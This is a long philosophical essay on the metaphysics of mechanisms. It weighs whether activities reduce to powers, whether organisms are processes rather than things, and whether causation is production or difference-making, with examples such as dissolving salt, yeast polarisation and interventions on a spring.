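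They make this argument on behalf of philosophers who already believe in powers. They themselves hold that mechanisms rest on relations of difference-making. Ioannidis and Psillos (2022) develop this view further in *Against Activities*.

The carrot example is persuasive. If scraping just is removing skin, "the peeler" is a better answer than "the scraping" to the question of what removed the skin. A dualist can reply that the scraping is the movement of the blade against the carrot, which may remove nothing if the blade is blunt. On that reading, the scraping does cause the removal. But many verbs in biology, like "remove", include the result. A channel has not *opened* unless it ends up open. For such verbs, Psillos and Ioannidis seem right that the activity cannot produce the result it includes, though it may still produce the next stage of the mechanism.

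### Does dependence make activities unreal?

Psillos (2003), in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, had already argued that things are more basic than activities, because every activity needs an entity but there could be entities that engage in no activities. For example, an atom of neon, a noble gas, exists whether or not it bonds with anything, and its full outer shell of electrons explains why it does not. Bonding therefore depends on atoms and their properties.

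Neon shows only that an atom can do without one particular activity, bonding. An atom that never bonds still moves, collides and absorbs light, and real entities that do nothing are hard to find. Psillos first put the general claim in terms of what is conceivable, but Illari and Williamson set that version aside in *In Defence of Activities* (2013) because people can conceive of impossible things. The reverse case, an activity without an entity, is even harder to find. Illari and Williamson consider a perfect vacuum that sucks in matter, but reply that even a vacuum arguably contains virtual particles and dark energy.

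Kaiser concedes to Psillos that entities in general can exist without doing anything. But an entity that never does anything is not a component of any mechanism, and the dualists' claim that entities and activities depend on each other concerns only components. Dualists can therefore accept that, in general, entities can exist without activities but not the reverse. It would then be hard for them to maintain that the two are equally fundamental outside mechanisms.

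Psillos and Ioannidis also have an argument that does not rely on idle entities. Glennan holds that every activity in the world is a particular occurrence, and they argue that each of these can be described in terms of things, properties and relations. A push, for example, is an object changing its position over time because another body has struck it. The formation of a chemical bond is a transfer or sharing of electrons, and the properties of the atoms, such as how strongly each attracts shared electrons, determine how it happens. They conclude that "activity" is an abstraction that corresponds to nothing beyond things, properties and relations.

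The new descriptions only replace one activity with several others, since "strike", "transfer", "share" and "attract" are also verbs for what things do. Properties plausibly determine an activity, but that does not make the activity identical to the properties. A stone's starting position, its speed and the forces on it determine the path of its fall, but the path is not any of these.

Glennan objects, in a passage Psillos and Ioannidis quote, that the reduction "reduces doing to having; it takes the activity out of activities". He says that properties and relations belong to a static language. Psillos and Ioannidis answer that bodies attract each other gravitationally because they *have* mass, and that some relations, such as being attracted by something, are dynamic while others, such as being taller than something, are static. Their answer shows that doing can depend on having, but it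 gives less support to the claim that doing *is* a kind of having, because a dualist will say that "is attracted by" names the activity of attracting, with the attracted body as the subject.

They also point to how molecules cross cell membranes. In active transport, the cell uses energy to pump molecules across, while in passive transport the molecules diffuse. Both are mechanisms, they argue, so a mechanism need not involve anything "active". This argument fails, since diffusing is on Machamer and colleagues' own list of activities.

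### What is a manifestation?

If dissolving is the manifestation of certain powers, the manifestation cannot be just another power, because water has the power to dissolve salt before anyone adds salt. A reduction of activities to powers therefore has to include manifestations too. If a manifestation is an occurrence in its own right, in which powers operate over time, it is very close to what dualists mean by an activity, and the reduction would only rename activities. But if it is a series of changes in properties, as Psillos and Ioannidis suggest, the substantivalist needs only powers and the changes they produce.

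The strongest form of substantivalism includes both powers and changes of property. It can distinguish different ways of producing the same change. An ion might change position in the same way whether water pulls it away from the crystal or a collision knocks it loose. A record of its positions would not show the difference, but someone who believes in powers can say that different powers were at work.

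In *The hybrid account of activities*, Kalewold (2024) uses a thought experiment to argue for the dualist side. If the universe froze in time, entities would still exist, with their capacities and many of their properties, but there would be no activities and no mechanism would be working. Kalewold concludes that activities are not capacities.

This is a sound argument for a conclusion that Piccinini can accept. He identifies activities with *manifestations* of powers, and in a frozen universe no power manifests itself and nothing changes its properties. So the thought experiment does not give dualists the distinction they need between activities and changes of property. Illari and Williamson explicitly do not rest their case on the contrast between actual activities and merely potential capacities. They think describing an activity also involves saying how things would act in other circumstances,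 so neither side can avoid talking about possibilities.

### Does aspirin show that activities come first?

Machamer and colleagues argue that one must identify an activity before one can identify a capacity. For example, one must know that aspirin produces headache relief to know that it has the capacity to do so. Psillos replies, as he does to the epistemic argument, that this concerns what we know and not what exists. A doctor may know of an infection only through the fever, but this does not make the fever more basic than the infection.

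Psillos's answer succeeds. The premise is also too strong, because a chemist can often tell from a new compound's structure that it will dissolve in water before anyone has tried it. The chemist has to know that compounds with similar structures dissolve, so the argument may hold for dissolving in general, but it does not hold for each substance's capacity to dissolve.

Illari and Williamson give a version of the argument that does not depend on how anyone finds out about capacities. A capacity is always a capacity *to do something in certain circumstances*, and in their view the activity is conceptually prior to the capacity for it. One can explain dissolving without mentioning solubility, but not solubility without mentioning dissolving. They say the same of powers and dispositions, so replacing "capacity" with either of those words does not avoid the argument.

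Kaiser replies that defenders of dispositions can accept this conceptual dependence without accepting activities. The concept of a poison depends on the concept of harm, for instance, but a bottle of poison can exist even if it never harms anyone. The thing done also need not be an activity in the dualist's sense. A substantivalist can define solubility as the capacity to go from being a crystal to being scattered ions, and this definition mentions only a change of properties.

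The argument from definition still shows that an ontology of things and capacities alone, with no occurrences, would be incomplete, because nobody can say what capacities are without mentioning what happens when things exercise them. Piccinini's account includes manifestations and so avoids this problem.

### One dissolving or two capacities?

Illari and Williamson compare the rival views by asking what an ontology is for. An ontology might be a generous inventory that describes everything science deals with, a shorter one that helps people understand the world, or a shorter one with as few basic items as possible. They claim that an ontology of entities and activities serves all three aims better than one of entities and capacities.

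Illari and Williamson claim that dualism needs few basic items, whereas Machamer and colleagues admitted that it is less parsimonious, because they compare it with different alternatives. Machamer and colleagues compared it with an ontology of entities and ordinary properties, and Illari and Williamson compare it with one that already includes capacities. They argue that an activity can involve any number of entities, but a capacity belongs to only one. When salt dissolves in water, there is one activity but two capacities, the water's capacity to dissolve salt and the salt's capacity to dissolve in water. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, the gene, the enzyme and the building blocks of the new RNA each need their own capacity, specified partly by the other participants. Illari and Williamson conclude that capacities multiply without limit.

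They note that philosophers who work on powers have recognised this difficulty. For example, Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum speak of "mutual manifestation partners", powers that manifest only together. This idea explains how several powers can have one joint manifestation, but it does not reduce the number of powers.

Kaiser asks which kind of parsimony matters. An ontology could have few general categories (entity and property) and many kinds of property, or more categories and fewer kinds within them. She doubts that having few categories and many kinds is worse if the goal of metaphysics is to reveal the fundamental structure of reality.

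One can also doubt Illari and Williamson's count of powers. Water dissolves table salt, sugar and many other substances, and it would be strange to credit it with a separate basic power for each. It dissolves many of them because its molecules have a positive end and a negative end. Someone who counts this underlying property finds one item where Illari and Williamson find many. However, this way of counting favours a substantivalist who explains capacities by ordinary properties such as charge. A philosopher who takes capacities as basic is less entitled to count this way.

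The other two aims do not settle the question either. An inclusive inventory of what scientists talk about would have to contain capacities as well as activities, since chemists measure solubility and physiologists measure conductance. Ease of understanding is no better a reason here than in the epistemic argument.

Illari and Williamson argued in 2011 that the metaphysics of mechanisms should be local, because scientists explain a phenomenon by looking at the region where the mechanism is. They thought this ruled out an account based on laws of nature. Psillos and Ioannidis observe that this argument supports powers and activities equally, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. They also reject it, partly because energy changes in cells obey global principles such as the conservation of energy, which even some defenders of powers find hard to state in terms of the powers of individual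 things.

### Pulling without moving

Capacities seem to handle some cases better than activities do. Persson, in *Mechanisms: Are activities up to the job?*, considers cases in which several causes contribute at once to the same property of the same object and nothing happens. For example, the earth pulls a hanging lamp down, its chain pulls it up with equal force, and the lamp stays where it is. Persson argues that the account of Machamer and colleagues cannot be applied to such cases. If activities produce change, there seems to be no activity when nothing changes, yet the earth and the chain are both contributing something. A philosopher who believes in capacities can say that both are exercising a capacity and that the effects cancel out.

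The objection succeeds against the definition of activities as producers of change. Illari and Williamson similarly reject that definition because some activities maintain stability. For example, the mechanism that regulates body temperature keeps it at 37 °C while the temperature outside varies. Without this definition, dualists can say that the earth and the chain are both pulling, and that pulling is an activity whether or not anything moves.

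But then a substantivalist will find it harder to treat every activity as a change of properties, because the lamp's position and speed stay the same. The substantivalist has to describe the pulls as forces on the lamp, and then say whether a force is a property, a relation or something one body does to another. Physics does not settle this, so the case is a problem both for identifying activities with changes and for the original definition of activities.

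### Glennan accepts activities but not dualism

Glennan changed his position in his 2017 book, *The New Mechanical Philosophy*. He now describes mechanisms in terms of entities and activities. A solitary walk, for example, counts as an activity although it is not an interaction. Kalewold lists five conditions that Glennan places on activities:

- They require entities that act or undergo the action.
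- They produce change in those entities.
- They manifest the powers of the entities involved.
- They are processes that take time.
- Most or all of them depend on underlying mechanisms.

The condition about powers is close to Piccinini's view, but Glennan does not conclude that activities reduce to powers. He writes that powers express capacities not yet manifested, whereas activities are actual doings. He still refuses to call himself a dualist.

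Glennan's critics disagree about how far he has moved. Kaiser, who worked from a prepublication version of the book, takes him to leave room for reducing activities to changes in the properties of entities. Psillos and Ioannidis take him to defend activities as a new category, and they quote his statement that activities cannot "naturally be reduced to properties of or relations between entities". This statement supports their reading, but it also makes Glennan's position unstable, because he denies both that activities reduce to entities with properties and that they are distinct from entities.

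One interpretation is that entities and activities cannot exist without each other and that people separate them only in thought, as they can think about a coin's shape without thinking about its size. On this reading, Glennan's disagreement with Machamer and colleagues is mostly about what makes two categories distinct.

His condition that activities depend on mechanisms also lets him explain particular activities, which the 2000 account did not do. For example, water dissolves salt because its molecules attract the salt's ions. Psillos and Ioannidis object that this explains one productive activity by another without explaining what it is to be productive. They are right, but the explanation is still useful to a chemist, who wants to know how water dissolves salt and doesn't need a general theory of production.

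### Could properties be derived from acting?

All the reductions so far start from things and their properties. *Acting-arrangement Ontology Introduced*, Pemberton's (2023) doctoral thesis at Durham University, starts instead from *acting*. He defines acting as the bringing about of changing, with examples such as attracting, pushing, heating and dissolving, and does not analyse "bringing about" further. Pemberton had earlier written with Cartwright on the importance of powers to modern science, but in the thesis he treats powers and all other properties as derivative. On this view, the simplest things have no parts, and all there is to them is how they act and where they are over time.

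His main example is mass. In a system such as the solar system, where gravity dominates, one can work out how each body accelerates from the positions of all the others. Each of the other bodies contributes a pull towards itself of strength

G × M × m / r²

where G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. Adding up the pulls on a body, with their directions, and dividing by its mass gives its acceleration. So there is a stable correlation between the arrangement of the bodies and the way they are changing. Most philosophers would say that the bodies pull on one another *because* they have mass. Pemberton says that each body brings about part of the changing, and that to ascribe mass to a body is to describe how it characteristically acts.

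This works well for gravity. A body's own mass cancels out of the calculation of its acceleration, so in such a system its mass shows only in what it does to other bodies. It works less well elsewhere. Mass also makes a loaded trolley harder to push than an empty one, and resisting a push looks more like a feature of the trolley than something it does. Pemberton allows for correlates of acting, such as being pushed, but a substantivalist will want to say that some things are harder to push than others because they have more mass.

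Unexercised capacities are another test for the proposal. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble although it is not dissolving. Pemberton attributes what a composite thing can do partly to the arrangement of its parts. He could therefore say that the salt is soluble because its ions, which constantly attract one another, are arranged in a way that water can break up. That is a good explanation of solubility, but it cannot apply to something without parts. If a particle with no parts has a power it is not using, nothing it is now doing can be the basis of that power.

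Pemberton also thinks that rival accounts have a problem about time. Between any two instants there is always another, so the state of the glass at one instant cannot bring about the state at the next, because there is no next instant. Acting avoids this problem because it goes on through time and never happens at a single instant. The objection applies to the idea that each momentary state produces the next. Defenders of powers can avoid it by saying that a power is at work for as long as it is in contact with its partner, but they then have to treat a manifestation as something that goes on through time, which makes it more like an activity.

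Pemberton claims that his ontology is more parsimonious than one based on properties and positions, since it has no basic properties. His main target is the view, associated with David Lewis, that the world is a vast mosaic of momentary states. His ontology is less obviously more parsimonious than Piccinini's. Piccinini takes it as given that things have certain powers, and Pemberton assumes that things act the same way in the same type of situation. A substantivalist can explain this consistency by saying that things keep their properties, while Pemberton has to treat it as a basic fact about how they act. He presents his arguments as a case for investigating the proposal further, not as a proof, which is a fair description of what they achieve. They do show that successfully translating activities into powers would not by itself make powers more basic, since someone might equally well translate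 powers into activities.

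## Are things themselves only slow processes?

Pemberton derives the properties of things from how they act, but he keeps things in his ontology. Process ontologists go further and treat a thing as a process that changes slowly enough to look fixed. In 1941 the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy described an organism's structures as slow processes and its functions as fast ones.

The idea is usually traced to Heraclitus, who held that everything flows like a river. Its best-known modern defender is Alfred North Whitehead, who argued in *Process and Reality* (1929) that the world consists of indivisible happenings he called "actual occasions", which make up all larger processes. Nicholas Rescher later wrote a plainer version, and his *On Situating Process Philosophy* (1999) defines a process as a structured sequence of stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* adds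 that the stages must cohere over time and follow a general pattern, so a storm is a process but a list of unrelated events is not.

Dupré and Nicholson (2018), in *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology*, apply the view to living things. They distance themselves from Whitehead because they find his prose close to unintelligible, reject his belief that mind is present throughout nature, and think of processes as continuous, not as strings of indivisible units. They claim that things exist, but only because processes do, and that what people call a thing is an abstraction from a fairly stable process. They suspect that this is true of the whole physical world, but argue for it mainly from three facts about life.

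### Turnover, life cycles and dependence

Organisms have to exchange matter and energy with their surroundings to stay alive. Dupré and Nicholson point out that a typewriter left in a loft for ten years will still be there, whereas a hamster will not last long. They give these approximate figures for how quickly the human body replaces its parts:

| Part of the body | Time to replace it |
|---|---|
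| Cells lining the stomach | 5 days |
| Cells of the outer skin | 2 weeks |
| Red blood cells | 4 months |
| Liver | 1 year |
| Skeleton | 10 years |

Molecules are replaced faster. An adult replaces about 8% of the body's protein each day. The rates differ greatly from one protein to another, but if every protein molecule had the same chance of being replaced, half would be gone in a little over eight days and about 8% would remain after a month.

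Dupré and Nicholson infer that, in general, no part of an organism is as old as the organism. But most neurons in the cerebral cortex are about as old as the person, and the proteins at the centre of the eye's lens last for life. Dupré and Nicholson argue that DNA is not an exception because cells rebuild it when they divide, but most of those neurons never divide again. So not all living matter is replaced, although an organism would die if turnover stopped.

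Their second fact is that organisms change drastically as they develop. A frog begins as an egg and becomes a tadpole with gills and a tail, then an adult with lungs and legs. Dupré and Nicholson doubt that these stages share any interesting property besides belonging to the same process. They conclude that the frog is the whole life cycle, so the egg is already an early part of a frog and, strictly speaking, does not develop into one.

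The third is that organisms depend on one another. Philosophers have traditionally expected a thing to have boundaries and to be able to exist on its own. The bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and makes nutrients that they cannot make themselves. It has lost so much of its genome that it could not survive outside them. Dupré and Nicholson think that whether this is one organism or two depends on what the biologist wants to know. Similarly, it makes sense to count a person and their gut microbes as one system when studying health, but as many organisms when tracing ancestry.

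### A spot that outlasts its molecules

Yeast provides a clear case of something that persists while its material changes. In *Polarization as a Process*, the cell biologists Glazenburg and Laan (2026) study how budding yeast establishes the site on its membrane where a daughter cell will grow. Proteins gather at one spot, and the bud emerges there. The usual explanation centres on Cdc42, a protein that is active when bound to a small molecule called GTP and inactive when bound to GDP, the form left after GTP is broken down. Active Cdc42 helps to recruit and activate more Cdc42 at the spot. More than a hundred other proteins also gather there.

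The spot takes minutes or tens of minutes to form, but many of its proteins stay for only seconds. Biologists can measure how long they stay by bleaching fluorescent proteins in the spot with a laser and timing how quickly the glow returns as unbleached ones arrive. Suppose a molecule stays for ten seconds on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. Then only about one in 400 of the molecules present at the start of a minute would stay until the end, yet the spot would still be there.

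The high concentration of protein persists as long as new proteins arrive as fast as others leave. This movement is also part of how the spot works. Polarisation is severely defective in mutants whose Cdc42 is permanently bound to GTP. Glazenburg and Laan suggest that constant cycling lets the cell correct or redirect the spot faster than it could if the proteins stayed in place.

Dupré and Nicholson explain persistence of this kind with Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries. Its stages belong to one storm because each helps to cause the next, and the surrounding winds continue to sustain it. This explanation sets no limit on how much the storm may change and still be the same storm. It also leaves some questions of identity without a definite answer. For example, the Missouri is longer than the upper Mississippi, but by convention people call it a tributary of the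 Mississippi. Dupré and Nicholson regard this vagueness as an advantage, because organisms also split and merge.

### Parts that need explaining

Machamer and colleagues treat activities as equal to entities, but this does not satisfy process ontologists such as Dupré and Nicholson. They think that activities in these accounts still play much the same role as properties do for a substantivalist, because the entities come first and the activities are what they do. But the entities themselves need explaining. Outside a specialised laboratory, a liver cell can survive only in a liver, and a liver needs its cells, so the liver and its cells keep each other in existence through their activities.

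They argue that biologists can treat something as an entity only if it is stable on the timescale of the process they are studying. Muscle contraction, for example, depends on filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. The filaments last much longer than a contraction, so biologists can treat them as fixed parts when explaining it. They can't do this when explaining how muscle grows during development, because no filament lasts through the whole process.

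Dupré and Nicholson conclude that mechanisms are useful idealisations and not the real building blocks of organisms. This goes further than the muscle example allows. A dualist can say that an entity need only last as long as the mechanism it takes part in, just as scaffolding holds up builders even though it stands for only a few months. The example does show that the list of entities depends on the timescale, which none of the standard definitions of a mechanism mentions.

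Nicholson argues that biologists have kept to a metaphysics of substances largely because they think of organisms as machines. A machine has a definite set of properties and exists whether or not it is running. A car stays intact without fuel, but an organism breaks down without food because its own activity continually rebuilds its structure. Machines also do not develop, reproduce or depend on others of their kind.

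These are good reasons not to think of an organism as a machine with fixed parts, but the new mechanists don't have to think of it that way. Machamer and colleagues' definition does not require parts to be permanent, and the replacement of worn-out proteins has a mechanism too. Dupré and Nicholson would answer that the parts of an organism cannot fully explain the whole, because the parts' stability depends on the whole. That counts against explanations that describe only the parts in isolation, but not against a mechanistic explanation that includes what the rest of the organism does to maintain them.

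### Does every activity need an entity?

Machamer and colleagues reply to process ontologists that, as far as they know, every activity in neurobiology and molecular biology is an activity *of* some entity. They therefore doubt that anyone can reduce entities to processes.

Dupré and Nicholson list several processes that don't seem to belong to any particular thing, including rain, wind, osmosis and fermentation. The biological examples are weak. Neither osmosis nor fermentation belongs to a single thing, but a dualist only needs them to have participants, and both have many. In osmosis, water molecules cross a membrane, and in fermentation, enzymes break down sugar.

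Process philosophers have a better answer, based on timescales. An enzyme lasts much longer than the reaction it speeds up, so a biochemist can treat it as a thing. But on a longer timescale it is a temporary pattern. If so, Machamer and colleagues' observation that every activity has an entity is compatible with the process view as well as their own, because each entity can still be a process.

Process ontologists still have to show that entities depend on activity, and this is harder for molecules than for organisms. A length of DNA can survive in a freezer for years without any metabolism. Glazenburg and Laan reply that isolated proteins are notoriously hard to keep stable and that cells constantly modify them, for instance by attaching phosphate groups. *Process and Practice* grants that current theories of proteins make them look like substances, but argues that the way researchers manage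 proteins' energy levels suggests that proteins are processes. However, a thing can be fragile without depending on activity, just as an ice sculpture is hard to preserve but does not have to do anything to keep its shape.

Physics might support process ontology, since in quantum field theory particles are excitations of fields. Dupré and Nicholson are unsure whether fields are processes or things, though they think fields are more like processes.

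### Things that change all the time

Steward (2020), in *Substances, Agents and Processes*, accepts nearly all the biology in the manifesto but denies that it counts against things. She follows Aristotle, who took animals to be the prime examples of substances and distinguished an animal's form from its matter. On his view, an animal can exchange all its matter and still be the same animal. The replacement of matter is a problem only for someone who identifies a thing with its current matter.

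On Steward's account, an organism can persist through its life cycle without keeping any interesting property throughout. Instead, the matter involved must be continuous in space and time, and the changes must follow a pattern typical of organisms of that sort. She imagines two conjoined tadpoles, one of which develops into a frog while the other remains attached as a lump that could not live by itself. Both are physically continuous with the frog, but only the first *is* the frog, because only it has gone through the changes by which tadpoles become frogs.

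Dupré and Nicholson also rely on continuity to say when two stages belong to the same process. Steward points out that they give no reason why someone who believes in things can't appeal to continuity too.

She finds the argument from dependence the most difficult. She accepts that it may be unclear whether her gut bacteria are parts of her, but sees no reason why a thing must have exact boundaries. She thinks Aristotle meant logical independence. A colour has to be the colour of something, whereas a horse is not *of* anything in that sense, even though it would die without grass.

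Steward's replies show that all three facts are compatible with an ontology of things. But the things she describes are rather similar to Dupré and Nicholson's processes, since her things are sustained by processes, can have vague boundaries, and get their identity from a pattern of change. The main remaining difference is that her organisms are continuants, wholly present at each moment, while Dupré and Nicholson's have earlier and later parts.

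Steward has another reason for wanting organisms to be things. She argues that animals act by starting and directing processes within themselves, so there must be an agent over and above those processes. She also doubts that a process could have experiences. Dupré and Nicholson agree that a whole organism influences its parts, but they think this is less mysterious if the whole and its parts are all processes. Steward's argument therefore needs the further claim that a process cannot be the whole that does the directing. Her doubt about experience is natural, but it is not obvious how a thing could have experiences either.

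### What makes a life cycle the one it is?

Austin argues in *Organisms, Activity, and Being* that process ontologists cannot say what an organism is without relying on the view they reject. They usually begin by asking how to follow an organism through time. One answer is that its stages are causally continuous. But a child's stages are also causally continuous with its mother's, so this answer would make mother and child a single organism.

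Some process ontologists add that the parts of an organism must interact more strongly with one another than with their surroundings. Austin objects that a fertilised egg and an adult hold together in different ways, so this requirement might divide one life among several organisms. He thinks a better addition is that organisms build themselves, with each stage constructing the next. This separates a child from its mother, but it does not identify what kind of organism the child is. A starfish and its plant-like relative, the crinoid, both build themselves, but their life cycles distinguish them.

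Austin then argues that what makes something an instance of one life cycle and not another is a stable set of dispositions to develop in certain ways. The stages it actually goes through cannot be what matters, since many tadpoles die before they become frogs. A turtle may fail to grow a shell, but an animal with no disposition to grow one would not be a turtle. If this is right, what an organism does follows from what it is, and process ontologists are wrong to hold the reverse.

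Austin is right that a life cycle involves tendencies as well as actual events, but processes can have tendencies too. A hurricane tends to weaken over land, and Dupré and Nicholson say that a process has causal powers because of its organisation and its relations to other processes. Austin considers the reply that deeper processes maintain an organism's dispositions, and answers that those processes will need dispositions of their own. They may, but a turtle embryo also keeps its dispositions only while its cells keep working. This ends in the same stand-off as the dispute over whether powers or activities come first. Austin's argument also concerns what makes an animal a *turtle*, which is a different question from what makes it the same individual as yesterday.

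### What would a biologist do differently?

Dupré and Nicholson compare substance ontology to classical physics, which works well for ordinary objects at low speeds but is not strictly true. However, experiments can decide between classical and modern physics because the two predict different results at high speeds, whereas a process ontologist and a dualist who agree about how fast proteins turn over will predict the same results.

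The two views may still lead biologists to different questions. If things are static by default, biologists need to explain only their changes, but if change is the default, they also have to explain why anything stays the same. Dupré and Nicholson think why things stay the same is the central question of physiology. They also cite a shift among microbiologists from asking whether a microbe is a pathogen to asking under what conditions it becomes one. Some gut microbes, for example, are harmless until something changes in their host. But the shift came partly from discoveries about microbes, and a substantivalist can accept it by saying that the capacity to cause disease, like the capacity to dissolve salt, needs a suitable partner.

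Glazenburg and Laan make the most specific recent proposals:

- Theories of yeast polarisation should state which moment they describe, because the spot stays at its peak for no more than about a minute.
- Modellers should use mathematics that allows for end states that keep moving, such as repeating cycles, and should derive more of their models from measurements of the whole cluster.
- Experimenters could make more use of methods that record which proteins are near a given structure over time.

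They also have a good reason for studying the cluster and not only Cdc42. Budding yeast cannot live without this protein, but some other fungi can, and some lack it, so a general explanation of polarisation in fungi cannot depend on it. A mechanist could reach the same conclusion by using an abstract schema whose entities differ between species.

Glazenburg and Laan acknowledge that the process view is still difficult to apply in experiments, since most of the available tools delete or label one gene or protein at a time. Yet these tools produced some of the best evidence they cite. Biologists altered a single protein and discovered that the spot depends on constant cycling, and they did not need to accept a process ontology to do so.

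*Nicholson and Dupré, Everything Flows*, Ferner's review of the book that opens with the manifesto, observes that many of the contributors argue for process ontology from its explanatory benefits. Ferner calls this approach one of the more controversial features of the project. Dupré and Nicholson reply that if process is the right concept for making sense of nature, that is as good a reason as anyone can expect for believing that nature consists of processes. But the benefits are not exclusive to process ontologists. A dualist can also ask how a cell maintains its proteins, and can count making and destroying them as activities.

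*In Defense of Pragmatic Processualism* (Valde 2018) makes the more modest claim that the two frameworks lead biomedical researchers to expect different things. In the first, researchers describe the properties that enable an entity to act, and in the second, they describe what keeps the entity stable. If a protein disappears from a cell, someone who thinks of it as a lasting part will probably look for whatever destroyed it. Someone who thinks of it as a pattern that the cell maintains will also check whether the cell has stopped making it. If the cell normally replaces the protein every few hours, a halt in production would be enough to explain the loss.

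## Do activities produce their effects, or is causing a matter of making a difference?

When a cell stops making a protein that it normally replaces every few hours, the protein disappears. The halt makes a difference to whether the cell keeps the protein, but it does nothing to the molecules already there. The cell's disposal machinery breaks those down, as it would have done anyway. Whether we call the halt or the machinery the cause of the loss depends on whether we take causing to mean making a difference to an effect or producing it.

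One view is that causing is *production*, in which a cause brings about its effect by doing something. Ioannidis and Psillos, in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, trace this view to Aristotle and the other, *difference-making*, to David Hume, who wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Most causes fit both views. A stone that breaks a window, for example, produces the break and makes a difference to whether it happens.

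Machamer and colleagues introduced activities as the producers of change. If causing is only making a difference, dualists need another reason to treat activities as basic.

### A family of verbs

Anscombe's claim that a more specific verb has to fill out the word "cause" comes from her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination* and rests on how people learn to speak. They learn "push", "wet", "carry" and "burn" to report what they see, and they can add the general word "cause" only to a language that already has such words. Some causal verbs, such as "infect", express a hypothesis rather than an observation. Anscombe also denied that a cause has to make its effect inevitable. A doctor may know that a patient caught a disease from a relative without believing that such contact always passes it on.

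In *Activities and Causation* (2002, in print 2004), Machamer argues that activities are enough to deal with the philosophical problems of causation. He offers near-synonyms for "activity", such as "process" and "way of acting", but no definition. He doubts that all productive changes have anything in common, and doesn't think the members of a good category need to share a feature. People learn to recognise running and breaking as easily as they learn to recognise flowers and bears. He takes the problem of causes to be finding out which entities and activities are at work in a given case. Jim Bogen similarly holds that it is simply a fact that some things exert causal influence and others do not.

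This leaves them without a general test for telling real production from what only looks like it. A shadow glides along a wall, and "glide" is a verb just as "push" is, but the shadow's position at one moment does not produce its position at the next. Salmon had proposed as a test that a causal process, unlike a shadow, can carry a mark made on it. Critics pointed out that a dented car casts a dented shadow, which stays dented as it moves. Salmon then added the requirement that the process would have kept its old character if nothing had marked it, so his test came to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances.

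Phil Dowe proposed instead that a causal process is the path of an object with a conserved quantity, such as energy or electric charge. Ioannidis and Psillos think that even this test needs a claim about what could happen, because a particle at rest has no momentum and neither does a shadow, but the particle could acquire some. They add that conserved quantities reveal little about causes in biology or medicine. Machamer and Bogen leave each science to sort real activities from false ones, which works well as long as scientists agree.

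### Intervening on a spring

James Woodward developed the most influential difference-making account, usually called *interventionism*, above all in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, X causes Y if some *intervention* on X would change Y. An intervention is an ideal experimental change, and it has to meet four conditions:

- It changes X.
- It overrides whatever else normally sets the value of X.
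- It affects Y only through X.
- It is unrelated to anything else that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

Suppose someone hangs weights on a spring that stretches by one centimetre for each newton of force. Changing the weight is a good intervention if nothing else about the spring changes, but a bad one if the heavier weights are also hot enough to soften the metal, because changing the weight would then also affect the length through heat. Pulling the spring longer by hand does not make the weight on it heavier, so the weight causes the stretch and not the reverse. Similarly, moving a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm.

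The one-centimetre rule relating force to stretch is false for weights large enough to bend the spring out of shape. Woodward calls a relation *invariant* if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, and he thinks relations with wider ranges explain more. So the rule can explain the stretch without being a universal law. Nobody has to carry out an intervention, or even be able to. The moon, for example, causes the tides because the tides *would* change if something moved the moon.

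Woodward does not claim to explain causation in non-causal terms. An intervention *changes* X, and changing something is a way of causing. Interventionism therefore faces a version of the objection that Machamer and colleagues leave "producing" unanalysed. Unlike them, Woodward gives scientists a procedure for testing causal claims, though he doesn't say what causation ultimately is.

A dualist will point out that "force → stretch" leaves out the activity connecting the two. An engineer would add that the weight twists the coil's wire and strains the bonds between its atoms. Woodward can include these steps as further variables, each making a difference to the next. In 2002 he proposed treating a whole mechanism this way, as an organised set of components whose behaviour follows invariant relations, where one can in principle change each relation without disturbing the others.

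### What follows from "the stone broke the window"

Psillos argues that activities need difference-making. If "the stone broke the window" means that the stone caused the window to break, it implies that the window would not have broken if the stone had not struck it. Claims about what would have happened if something had been different are called *counterfactuals*. Psillos thinks they are part of what distinguishes the stone from whatever else was nearby, and he concludes that they are in a sense more basic than mechanisms. Adding more mechanism does not remove the need for them. If one explains how part A affects part B through a part C between them, one then has to explain how A affects C.

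One claim can imply another without depending on it. "The jug holds a litre of water" implies that a litre would come out if someone emptied the jug, and the water in the jug makes this true. Someone who believes in production can say that the stone's breaking the window likewise makes the corresponding counterfactual true.

A cause can also produce an effect without making a difference to whether it occurs. Longworth describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor watches, ready to fire if the trainee does not. The trainee's shot kills the victim, but the victim would have died without it. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Something similar happens in genetics, where deleting a gene sometimes has no visible effect because another gene takes over its function, even though the first gene was performing that function before the deletion.

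Maudlin makes a related point with two particles. Suppose particles affect each other only when they are extremely close. Particle P was at rest and then moved, and only particle Q came close to it in between. Anyone who knows this and the laws of motion knows that Q's collision set P moving. But they may have no idea what P would have done otherwise, since the surroundings might contain equipment designed to move P if Q missed. So one can know a cause without knowing the counterfactual. The example gives weaker support to the view that activities produce their effects, because the reasoning relies on laws of motion, which dualists had hoped to do without.

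Defenders of difference-making have several ways of dealing with backups. David Lewis proposed that C causes E if a chain of counterfactual dependence connects C to E. The death depends on the bullet already in flight, since by then the supervisor has decided not to fire, and the bullet depends on the trainee's shot. But this proposal can count too many events as causes. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, yet few people would say the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

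Woodward instead holds the backup fixed as it actually was. Given that the supervisor doesn't fire, the death depends on whether the trainee does. This gives the right answer here, but the method requires knowing which route the actual cause took and which was only in reserve. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, complain that such repairs have gradually moved counterfactual theories away from their original idea.

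### The canary and the cricket ball

Glennan accepted the counterfactuals but tried to make mechanisms more basic. On his early view, a mechanism connecting the key to the engine makes it true that a car would start if someone turned the key. Ioannidis and Psillos object that this account cannot hold at every level. The parts of each mechanism interact according to counterfactuals, which lower-level mechanisms make true, but at the lowest level no mechanisms remain. The counterfactuals there have to hold by themselves or because of laws of nature, and everything at higher levels depends on them.

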